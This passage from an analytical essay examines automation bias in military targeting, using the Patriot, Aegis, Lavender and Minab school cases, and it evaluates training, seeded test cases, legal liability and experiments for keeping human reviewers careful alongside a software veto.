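If anything, the Vincennes case supports adding a machine key. Software that compared the crew's report of a dive with the radar's record of a climb could have blocked the launch and shown the contradiction, without anyone having to find a small number on a crowded console. The rule would need to compare the report with the radar record, because a ban on firing at climbing aircraft would also protect enemy fighters.

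### Patriot crews and Aegis crews

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based counterpart to Aegis. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot software classified two friendly aircraft as incoming missiles. On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. On April 2, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Patriot can run at several levels of automation. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, and the operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it launches missiles at anything that meets set criteria unless the operator stops it.

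Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default because ballistic missiles leave little time to respond. But according to Kahn and colleagues, a person confirmed the engagement in some of the 2003 accidents, which made those errors of commission.

Cummings wrote that operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The figures may describe different modes or stages of an engagement, but the board's figure is more reliable for the Tornado because the board investigated that shot. The board also thought that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, since the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

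The crew had learned not to wait before engaging. Kahn and colleagues quote a description of Patriot operators as biased toward "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Critics said their training relied on rote drills and gave them little practice in judgment. The military had regarded Patriot as a success in the 1991 Gulf War, and that reputation added to the operators' trust.

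The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while Patriot had engaged only nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, software that recognised every missile but mistook one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile would raise about as many false alarms as true ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would be wrong about half the time, but could go weeks without seeing an error because so few flights would trigger an alarm.

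Patriot is the clearest of these cases of reduced human scrutiny, but the Army had largely encouraged it by using doctrine and drills to teach crews to trust the software from the start. The laboratory studies would predict a slower drift into complacency, over months of good results. A commander could produce the same behaviour as the Army did by telling officers that a machine veto was the main safeguard.

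Aegis offers comparable levels of automation, but the Navy ran it differently. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, even when the software could do it alone. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may be faulty. But it also tells crews to assume that an aircraft is hostile if time is short and they can't get the correct response, so teaching people to doubt a machine does not necessarily make them slower to shoot. The manual came out three years after the *Vincennes* incident, so it isn't evidence of what that crew had learned.

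The contrast between the two services suggests that policy affects how much people rely on a machine, but it can't show which policy is safer. The systems operated in different places against different threats. Aegis's worst accident killed nearly a hundred times as many people as the two Patriot shootdowns, but it hit an airliner, which carries more people than two warplanes.

### Lavender and the twenty-second review

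In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in the Israeli magazine *+972*, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as a program that rated residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. A manual check of a sample of several hundred cases had found it right about 90% of the time.

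One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check was mainly meant to confirm that the target was a man. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would be wrongly marked as militants, and checking only their sex would remove only the women among them.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the definitions in international law.

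The two accounts could both be partly true. Officers under pressure may not have carried out the independent examination that the rule required. The 20 seconds may also have covered only the last step, after other analysts had spent much longer on the same person. To estimate the actual scrutiny, an investigator would need to know the total time people spent on a target and what evidence they opened. Unnamed officers who worked on part of the process may not have known that.

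According to Abraham, the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to check why the program had chosen someone. As with Patriot, the organisation had decided how closely people should check the machine's output, so the officers' account, even if accurate, doesn't show that individuals became careless because they trusted the software.

The testimony reveals more about moral buffering. One officer, who trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier, said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." His remark is much closer to Cummings's argument than anything in the Patriot record. But the machine that made it easier for him had selected whom to kill, so his remark shows that a moral buffer can exist in war, but not that a machine's veto would create one.

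### The school in Minab

American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the number of civilians killed at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with help from the Maven Smart System, command and intelligence software built by Palantir. As of November 26, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks.

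The error began with an old record from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had classified the site as military when it was part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images reviewed by Just Security show that a fence separated the school from the base by 2016, and that the school had bright paint and playgrounds. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a Decoder article that draws on the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the analyst recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry.

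The school is a real case of the invisible errors in the earlier invented example.

In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed software warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If these reports are right, the commanders went ahead despite the software's warnings and were not lulled by a lack of them.

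The evidence of over-reliance concerns Maven. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that a Bloomberg investigation found some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it didn't. This is the closest any of these cases comes to an officer assuming that the computer would have stopped them from making a mistake.

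Several things weaken it as evidence. It comes second-hand through an openly partisan newsletter whose headline blames AI, though the article also lists old intelligence and staff cuts as causes. The article doesn't establish how many people held this expectation, whether they were the ones who approved the target, or whether they skipped a check because of it. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in that data, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If Palantir is right about Maven's role, the staff were relying on a check that the software never made.

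Maven's part in choosing the target is also unclear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) states that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site. A letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) describes "preselected lists of targets", and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says the compound probably came from a list that the United States had compiled over decades. Both accounts could be true if Maven drew on that list. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision, but automation bias could still have influenced that person.

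Causes other than complacency could explain the poor review. Pentagon leaders had cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Schwartz, in *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*, cites an NPR report that Central Command had only one person assigned to this work when the war began. Erfan writes that there were previously ten and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably an ordinary human wartime mistake and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it.

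Speed may matter more than trust. Defense One (2026) argues that Maven lets the targeting process move faster than humans can validate its steps. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics made a similar point at a hearing in Washington. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but this is the rate of strikes, not the time anyone spent on a target, because many people work at once and much of the review should happen earlier. According to Semafor, people would normally look over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they would ask for software to compare satellite images for changes. It isn't known whether anyone did, or whether Central Command ordered target vetting, an optional process that checks the intelligence behind a target.

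The reports are good evidence that people scrutinised the school too little. Trust in software could be the reason, but the reports don't establish it, because an officer who had no time to look for stale data would have approved the same strike as one who expected Maven to catch it.

### The checks added to Maven

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (September 22, 2026), which cites Bloomberg, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts decide whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command also uses more public information in its targeting and has strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

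Maven's new functions are the most direct real example of a machine check on lethal decisions. Palantir, quoted by Erfan, says they flag "inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself and that commanders still decide, so the check is not a veto. But it gives the people who review targets a reason to think that software will also look for their mistakes.

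The staff who expected Maven to catch stale data before Minab may have been wrong about what the software did. That expectation is now partly correct, which makes relying on Maven more reasonable but could also make people slower to notice when they rely on it too much.

The new checks should be able to catch an error like the one at Minab if the software compares the old record with newer images or public sources. The school's playground markings were visible in a 2018 satellite image. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour automatically comparing records with services such as Google Maps. The comparison could send anomalies to a person for review, who could then see that a school had been misrecorded.

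Comparing records would miss some other errors. If a family moved into an empty barracks last week, maps and satellite images might not show it. If the newer source had copied a wrong label from the old database, the two would agree. Even when everyone agrees on what the building is, comparing records does not settle whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

The software also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. An analyst who sees a flag can take the school off one list, but it could appear on another unless someone also changes the original entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, according to The Decoder, and its replacement is years late.

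Commanders reportedly bypassed the earlier warnings about old intelligence, and they may have seen a great many of them. American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. If most entries for Iran carried a similar warning, it would have done little to help commanders recognize which building was a school, much as marks on most healthy mammograms did little to help radiologists find cancer. A warning such as "playground visible in 2018" would be harder to dismiss than "data more than five years old".

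Neither Central Command nor Palantir has published how many wrongful strikes the new checks miss, how many false alarms they raise, or whether analysts now open fewer images themselves. Even a fall in civilian deaths would be hard to interpret, because Central Command changed its human procedures at the same time as the software. Deaths could fall because human review improved, even if the software did little, or because the software caught enough errors to outweigh a decline in human review.

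### Checking the results of strikes

Larry Lewis founded the Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence at the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", which he thinks the debate about who decides misses. He argues that a military that doesn't assess what each operation did can't tell whether its tools make things better or worse, and doesn't learn from its mistakes.

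Lewis has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that simply copies existing military work can speed up this kind of error. He also says militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

His argument fits the laboratory evidence that individual feedback keeps people careful. But the results have to reach the people who approve strikes. CNN's sources said that Central Command had restricted what investigators learned about Minab to a handful of officers, while other commanders who could have used the findings were still launching strikes on Iran.

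The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two, which check whether the weapon hit and damaged the target, were complete within a week of the Minab strike. In the third, DIA analysts usually examine all the relevant intelligence to work out what happened. Nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, according to Cohen. A US official said the first two had shown the need for an independent investigation, which was meant to replace the third. CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

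Checking afterwards also works only for mistakes that someone notices. Minab drew worldwide attention because the missiles hit a school full of children. A strike on a family in a house that the database lists as a militant hideout might be recorded as a success. A military that followed Lewis's advice would need to examine some strikes that nobody had complained about.

### What the cases leave out

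None of these cases has a comparison group. An investigator would want to see the same reviewers judge similar targets with and without Maven to find out whether it made them less careful. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, comes closer by looking at the early use of military AI in Somalia. He finds that civilian harm increased when the United States introduced AI to its targeting, and he finds no evidence that the AI reduced it. That counts against the idea that such tools make war safer on their own. But a comparison over time can't separate the software's effects from those of other changes in a war, such as more strikes or looser rules. Findings about software that helps find targets also may not apply to software that checks them.

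The people involved also have strong reasons to shift blame in their accounts, a software company to the data and an officer to the software. Staff who say after 156 deaths that they thought Maven would catch the error may be describing an expectation that made them careless, or an excuse that occurred to them later. The first would be reduced vigilance and the second would be closer to a moral buffer, but it is hard to tell which it was from an interview months afterwards.

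Disasters also give a misleading picture of how well two checks work together. In the earlier invented example, a careful officer working alone let 10 of 50 wrongful strikes go ahead. An officer who had slackened enough to miss half of the wrongful strikes, but who worked with a machine veto, let 7 go ahead. An inquiry into any of those 7 would find that the officer had overlooked the evidence and that the software had raised no alarm. Those findings would seem to prove that the machine had made the officer careless and the system more dangerous, although the system had become safer.

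The strikes that the software stopped would be more informative. If the software checked strikes after the officer approved them, it would block about 18 that this officer had approved, compared with about 7 if the officer were still careful. That rise would reveal the officer's decline before anyone died from it. But when software stops a strike on a school, there are no deaths to investigate and usually no reporters asking questions, so outsiders are unlikely to hear about it.

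## Ways to keep the human check careful and to measure it

Telling operators to check the machine is the easiest way to encourage care, but it does very little on its own. In the flight simulation that compared people working alone with two-person crews, Skitka told some participants that they could verify the automated aid's instructions and others that they must. For half of the participants, the screen also showed the word "Verify" with every instruction. Neither the order nor the prompt significantly reduced errors of omission or commission. Participants told they must verify still followed an average of 3.31 of 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told they could.

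In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 because drivers were misusing its steering software. An update made the alerts more prominent and suspended the software for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update came without training, and drivers could ignore some of the new safety features. Four months later the American road safety regulator opened an investigation that covered the update. Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations set standards for what users must understand about a system before they use it.

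### Holding operators to account

Accountability is better supported by evidence, at least among students. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's participants made fewer errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or their accuracy. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result in a simulated combat task, where 52 students identified targets with help from software that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate software made more mistakes, but the difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their decisions.

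By contrast, when Mosier and colleagues made some professional pilots accountable in a simulated flight, it had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Airline pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes, so the experiment's added accountability may have made little difference. The same could be true of officers who approve strikes.

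Cummings's argument depends on a link between feeling responsible and checking carefully, and the pilots' answers are some of the best evidence for that link. But the researchers found it only when they looked back through their data, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. If so, requiring an officer to type their name to accept responsibility, as Arkin's responsibility advisor does, would not necessarily make them feel more responsible or check more carefully.

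A commander may never learn whether a strike hit the right target, but will know if an officer took too long or refused to approve it. Officers will then be judged mainly on delays and refusals, which gives them a reason to approve strikes. A commander can avoid this by judging officers partly on test cases with a known right answer.

### Letting operators see the machine fail

Letting people experience a machine's failure has more effect than telling them it can fail. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), 23 engineering students ran the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When something broke, software raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault. The experimenters told all the students that the software might fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of the students, the software also missed two of the ten faults in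 an hour of training, and the experimenters made sure that these students noticed.

In the test that followed, the software handled nine faults correctly and then raised no alarm for the tenth. It missed another fault later and gave a wrong diagnosis at the end.

| | Only told that the software could fail | Also saw it miss two faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the software raised no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
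| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

This is a large effect for an hour of training, but very few people took part. The percentages for the first missed fault correspond to 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so two students seem to be missing from the count.

The gap had closed by the time of the second missed fault, apparently because one failure during the test taught the untrained students as much as two failures in training had taught the others. With weapons, that first failure could kill a family, and the officer might never find out about it and so not learn from it.

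The training worked only for the kind of failure the students had seen. It did not make them check the software's diagnoses more carefully, and 74% of all the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. A fifth of those who followed it had opened all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, wrong diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them check more when the software was silent.

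Officers who work with a machine veto should practise on wrongful strikes that the software fails to flag. Practising on legitimate strikes that it wrongly blocks would teach them to question its vetoes, which is a different skill.

Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* was too pessimistic about training, at least for errors of omission, provided the training includes real failures and not just warnings about them. The students took the test on the same day as the training, so it's unclear how long the benefit lasts. An officer who watched the software perform well for six months might return to old habits, so a force would probably need to repeat the training.

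### Committing first and giving reasons

Designers can also make people record their own decision before they see the machine's, which happens automatically when the machine is a backstop. This prevents copying, but officers can still rely on the machine's later verdict. American radiologists were supposed to read each mammogram before seeing the computer's results, and computer-aided detection still didn't help them find more cancers.

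An interface could ask the officer for more than a yes or no. Research on people's tendency to overlook rare targets gives some idea of which demands help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts to correct this tendency. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate it. Using an eye tracker to show people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at did not make them search more thoroughly. Recording them on video improved their detection overall, but they still did worse when targets were rare.

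When Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that looked *most like* the target, instead of asking whether a target was present, people no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones. But the effect returned when Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second question, about whether the chosen item really was a target.

The equivalent for strikes would be to make the officer name the strongest sign that a site is civilian before deciding. The officer would be more likely to notice the playground, but could still dismiss it and approve the strike. Even then, a colleague could read the recorded answer. Officers would also have to raise a suspicion about every legitimate strike, and those who write hundreds of these may start to reuse the same sentence.

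The machine's explanations seemed to help the Israeli personnel, but they are less dependable than reasons from the officer because they can also encourage misplaced trust. When the machine raises no objection, it also has little to explain beyond what it checked.

### Seeded cases at airports

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with threat image projection, which inserts a prerecorded picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When screeners press a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it had inserted a fake one. If it had, they examine the bag again without the fake item. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the system measures performance, makes threats appear less rare, and gives screeners feedback that real threats occur too seldom to provide.

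Screeners' scores on inserted images predict how well they catch real objects. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million inserted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, which the screeners caught 79% of the time. A screener whose score on inserted images was one standard deviation higher had about 46% better odds of catching a real item, equivalent to a detection rate of about 85% rather than 79%.

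However, screeners caught a larger share of the inserted items than of the real ones. In an earlier study, screeners judged about a third of the inserted images unrealistic. An officer who catches 90% of seeded wrongful strikes might therefore catch a smaller share of real ones.

Seeding can improve detection as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues asked students to look for a T or an O among similar letters, with each target appearing in 10% of the displays. In one experiment with 32 students, adding extra displays that always contained a target raised detection in the ordinary displays from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students' eyes went sooner to letters that resembled the target they had seen most often in the extra displays, but they did not examine more letters.

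This may make people better at finding only the kinds of target they are shown. In another of their experiments, with 160 students, some people saw only one of the two targets in the extra displays. They became better at finding that target but not the other. If a force seeded its reviews with strikes on marked hospitals, officers might become better at noticing emblems, which the software can already recognise, but not at noticing that a database entry is ten years old. Most of the seeded cases should therefore contain errors that the software can't detect, and vary enough that officers can't learn a single pattern.

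Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to people's belief that targets are more common, since feedback alone did not seem to explain it. Cymek found that individual feedback kept people careful when they shared a task. These results are compatible, because people can slacken when they expect to find nothing and also when they expect nobody to notice.

Seeding a live targeting system with fake strikes would be much more dangerous than seeding a baggage queue with fake bombs, because an officer who approves a fake strike could kill the people at its coordinates. A force would have to run seeded cases in exercises, or put a separate barrier between them and any weapon. The machine veto could not be that barrier, since the most useful seeded cases are ones it lets through.

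Officers might also treat a suspicious real strike as a test. Buser and colleagues warn that once the airport system reports that it inserted nothing, screeners may wrongly assume the bag is safe. An officer who questions a strike and learns that it is not a test might likewise take the answer as clearance.

### What suits a backstop

Under the effort model, running the veto on a random half of strikes without telling officers which half would backfire, even though it might make them less sure of the backstop. In the invented example of 50 wrongful strikes, the software would miss 64% of them instead of 28%, because half would never reach it. Officers would still have some reason to make less effort and would catch only about 51%. About 15.6 wrongful strikes would pass, compared with 10 if there were no software.

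Telling officers what the software can't detect is more promising, but it may also make them feel free to neglect everything else. If officers in the example stopped looking for errors visible to the software but still caught 80% of the invisible ones, the software would miss 4 visible errors and the officers would miss 2 invisible ones. Those 6 are still fewer than the 10 that would pass with an officer alone, so some neglect is tolerable as long as the software works as well as its makers believe.

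The larger danger is an incomplete list. Suppose nobody thought to list 3 of the 10 invisible errors, and officers look only for the errors on the list. All 3 would pass, along with 4 visible errors and about 1.4 of the other invisible ones, or about 8.4 in total. It would be safer to give officers a short list of what the software *does* check and leave everything else to them, including errors nobody had foreseen.

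Relying on the software to catch visible errors is also risky because the software can stop working. If an enemy disabled the emblem detector without anyone noticing, officers who had stopped looking for emblems would let all 40 visible errors through. A force that divides the work this way needs to test the software every day with cases it should block, and its officers need regular practice without the software.

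Of the remedies with experimental support, training with faults the machine misses suits a backstop best, because it deals with the same situation, in which something is wrong and the machine gives no warning. Seeded cases can provide regular practice and the known answers needed for accountability.

### What international rules ask for

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls for militaries to train the people who use AI or approve its use so that they understand what it can and can't do, partly to reduce automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding. It also doesn't specify what kind of training would count, although Bahner and colleagues found a large difference between warning people about failures and letting them experience some.

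A treaty from the United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons might not cover a machine veto, because a human chooses the target and orders the strike. Yet the officer could rely on the software just as heavily.

### Whether the law can punish complacency

Criminal law could in principle give officers a reason to check, but liability mostly depends on what a person knew. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) considers an operator who lets an autonomous weapon attack a civilian car that the weapon has mistaken for a military vehicle. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), attacking civilians is a war crime only if the person intends to attack them and knows that they are civilians. An operator who trusted the machine's identification would usually lack that knowledge.

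The operator's mistake only has to be honest, not reasonable, although a court may infer from a very unreasonable mistake that the operator is lying. Similarly, the war crime of causing excessive civilian harm requires that the attacker actually judged the harm to be excessive, and someone who relied on a machine's faulty picture of the area probably never made that judgment.

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a broader standard that includes recklessness, which means accepting a risk one has foreseen. That standard could cover an officer who suspected the software was wrong and fired anyway, but not one who trusted it so much that they never considered the risk. Only a standard of negligence would cover complacency, because negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed.

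Commanders who were misled themselves could use the same defence as operators. They can also be held responsible for the actions of people under their command, but normally only if a subordinate committed a crime. Coco doubts that an operator who lacked the necessary knowledge did so. Some scholars argue that an unlawful act should be enough even if nobody had a guilty mind, but courts have not adopted this view.

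The same reasoning would apply to an officer with a machine veto. It is easier to show that this officer directed the attack, since the software never proposes one. But an officer who says "I thought the computer would have stopped me" could still have made an honest mistake about the target.

This gives officers an incentive not to look at the photographs. An officer who opens them, sees a playground and approves the strike has the knowledge that could make it a crime, and so is in more legal danger than one who never opens them. One scholar, McFarland, has proposed treating wilful blindness as knowledge, but no ICC case has endorsed this. The proposal also would not cover a complacent officer who suspects nothing, because it applies only to people who strongly suspected the truth and avoided confirming it.

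Coco suggests that lawmakers consider crimes based on negligence, or even liability without fault, that carry lower sentences than intentional crimes. He also proposes that operators explain in full why they approved a machine's choice or did not veto it, and that designers make machine errors easier to notice.

A negligence law would need a baseline for how well a careful officer performs. If experienced officers working alone miss 20% of a certain kind of error, missing one such error is weak evidence of negligence. Seeded cases could supply that baseline.

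### A test that a force could run

A force could test whether a machine veto makes officers less careful by using prepared strike packages, the files of images and intelligence on which officers base their decisions. Most packages would be legitimate, but some would contain an error that careful reviewers had agreed should stop the strike. The software would be able to detect only some of these errors.

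The force would then randomly assign officers to review the packages either with the machine veto or alone. Officers in both groups would record their verdict before the software gave any result. Approving a wrongful strike would count as a human miss even if the software later blocked the strike. Otherwise, good software would hide the decline the test is meant to find. The organisers should separately count the wrongful strikes that both the officer and the software missed, in case they tend to miss the same ones.

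The force would also need to count how often officers refuse legitimate packages, because an officer who refused everything would have a miss rate of zero. The airport system that Buser and colleagues studied could not count false alarms separately from bags that screeners rejected for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid.

The number of seeded cases depends on how small a decline the force wants to detect. Let $p_1$ be the human miss rate without the veto and $p_2$ the human miss rate with it. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

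$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

independent seeded cases. If officers working alone miss 20%, the numbers are as follows.

| Human miss rate with the veto | Seeded cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 25% | about 1,090 |
| 35% | about 135 |
| 50% | about 36 |
| 71% | about 11 |

In the earlier example, a rise to 71% cancels the veto's benefit. A force could detect such a severe decline in officers' vigilance with a very small exercise, although the formula is only approximate for so few cases. It would need a much larger exercise to show that their vigilance had hardly changed.

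If one officer reviews several cases, the results are not fully independent, because some officers are more careful than others. With five seeded cases per officer and a modest correlation of 0.1 between one officer's results, the number of cases needed in each group rises by 40%, from 135 to about 189, which requires 38 officers per group.

Keeping wrongful packages realistically rare adds to the reviewing time. If only 5% of packages are wrongful, 135 seeded cases require 2,700 packages in each group. At 15 minutes per package, the two groups together would spend 1,350 hours on reviews. Making 20% of packages wrongful would cut this to about 340 hours, but officers would soon realise that errors were common and look harder. The test could then miss a decline in vigilance that occurs when errors are rare.

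Officers also need to have used the software for some time, because a one-day exercise can't show how months of good results affect their attention. A third group could consist of officers who have used the veto for a year but review the packages without it. If they did worse than officers who had never had the software, the force would know that the software had affected their skills or habits. If they did just as well, any decline in the group with the veto would more likely come from relying on the veto.

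The force should use the results to judge the arrangement before individuals. In the airport data, screeners had to see an average of 125 inserted images before their scores were reliable enough to compare groups, and 214 before the scores met the usual standard for decisions about individuals, such as assigning more training. These numbers rose as the screeners improved, because when nearly everyone scores above 90%, the scores barely differ. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when this happens.

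### Signs of decline between tests

Ordinary records can give earlier warnings, though none is conclusive. Shorter reviews are the easiest sign of declining care to monitor, but officers also become faster with practice. And the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot had checked them missed more defects than those who worked alone, though they spent no less time. A sudden drop in review times is therefore a reason to run a test, but tests are still needed when times are steady.

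If officers refuse fewer strikes, they may have stopped checking the proposals, or headquarters may have started sending better ones. If the machine backstop is also blocking more of the strikes they approve, the officers have probably stopped checking.

The most worrying sign is an officer who refuses only strikes that the software also flags, because the human check then adds nothing to the machine check. To detect this, the force has to run the software on strikes that officers have already refused, which a backstop would normally never receive. In the invented example, the software passes 14 wrongful strikes, and a careful officer refuses about 11 of them. An officer who has become less careful across the board, and misses half of all wrongful strikes, refuses 7. An officer who has learned to check only for what the software can detect might refuse almost none of the 10 errors it cannot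 detect, yet still refuse enough other strikes to seem diligent to a commander who counts only total refusals.
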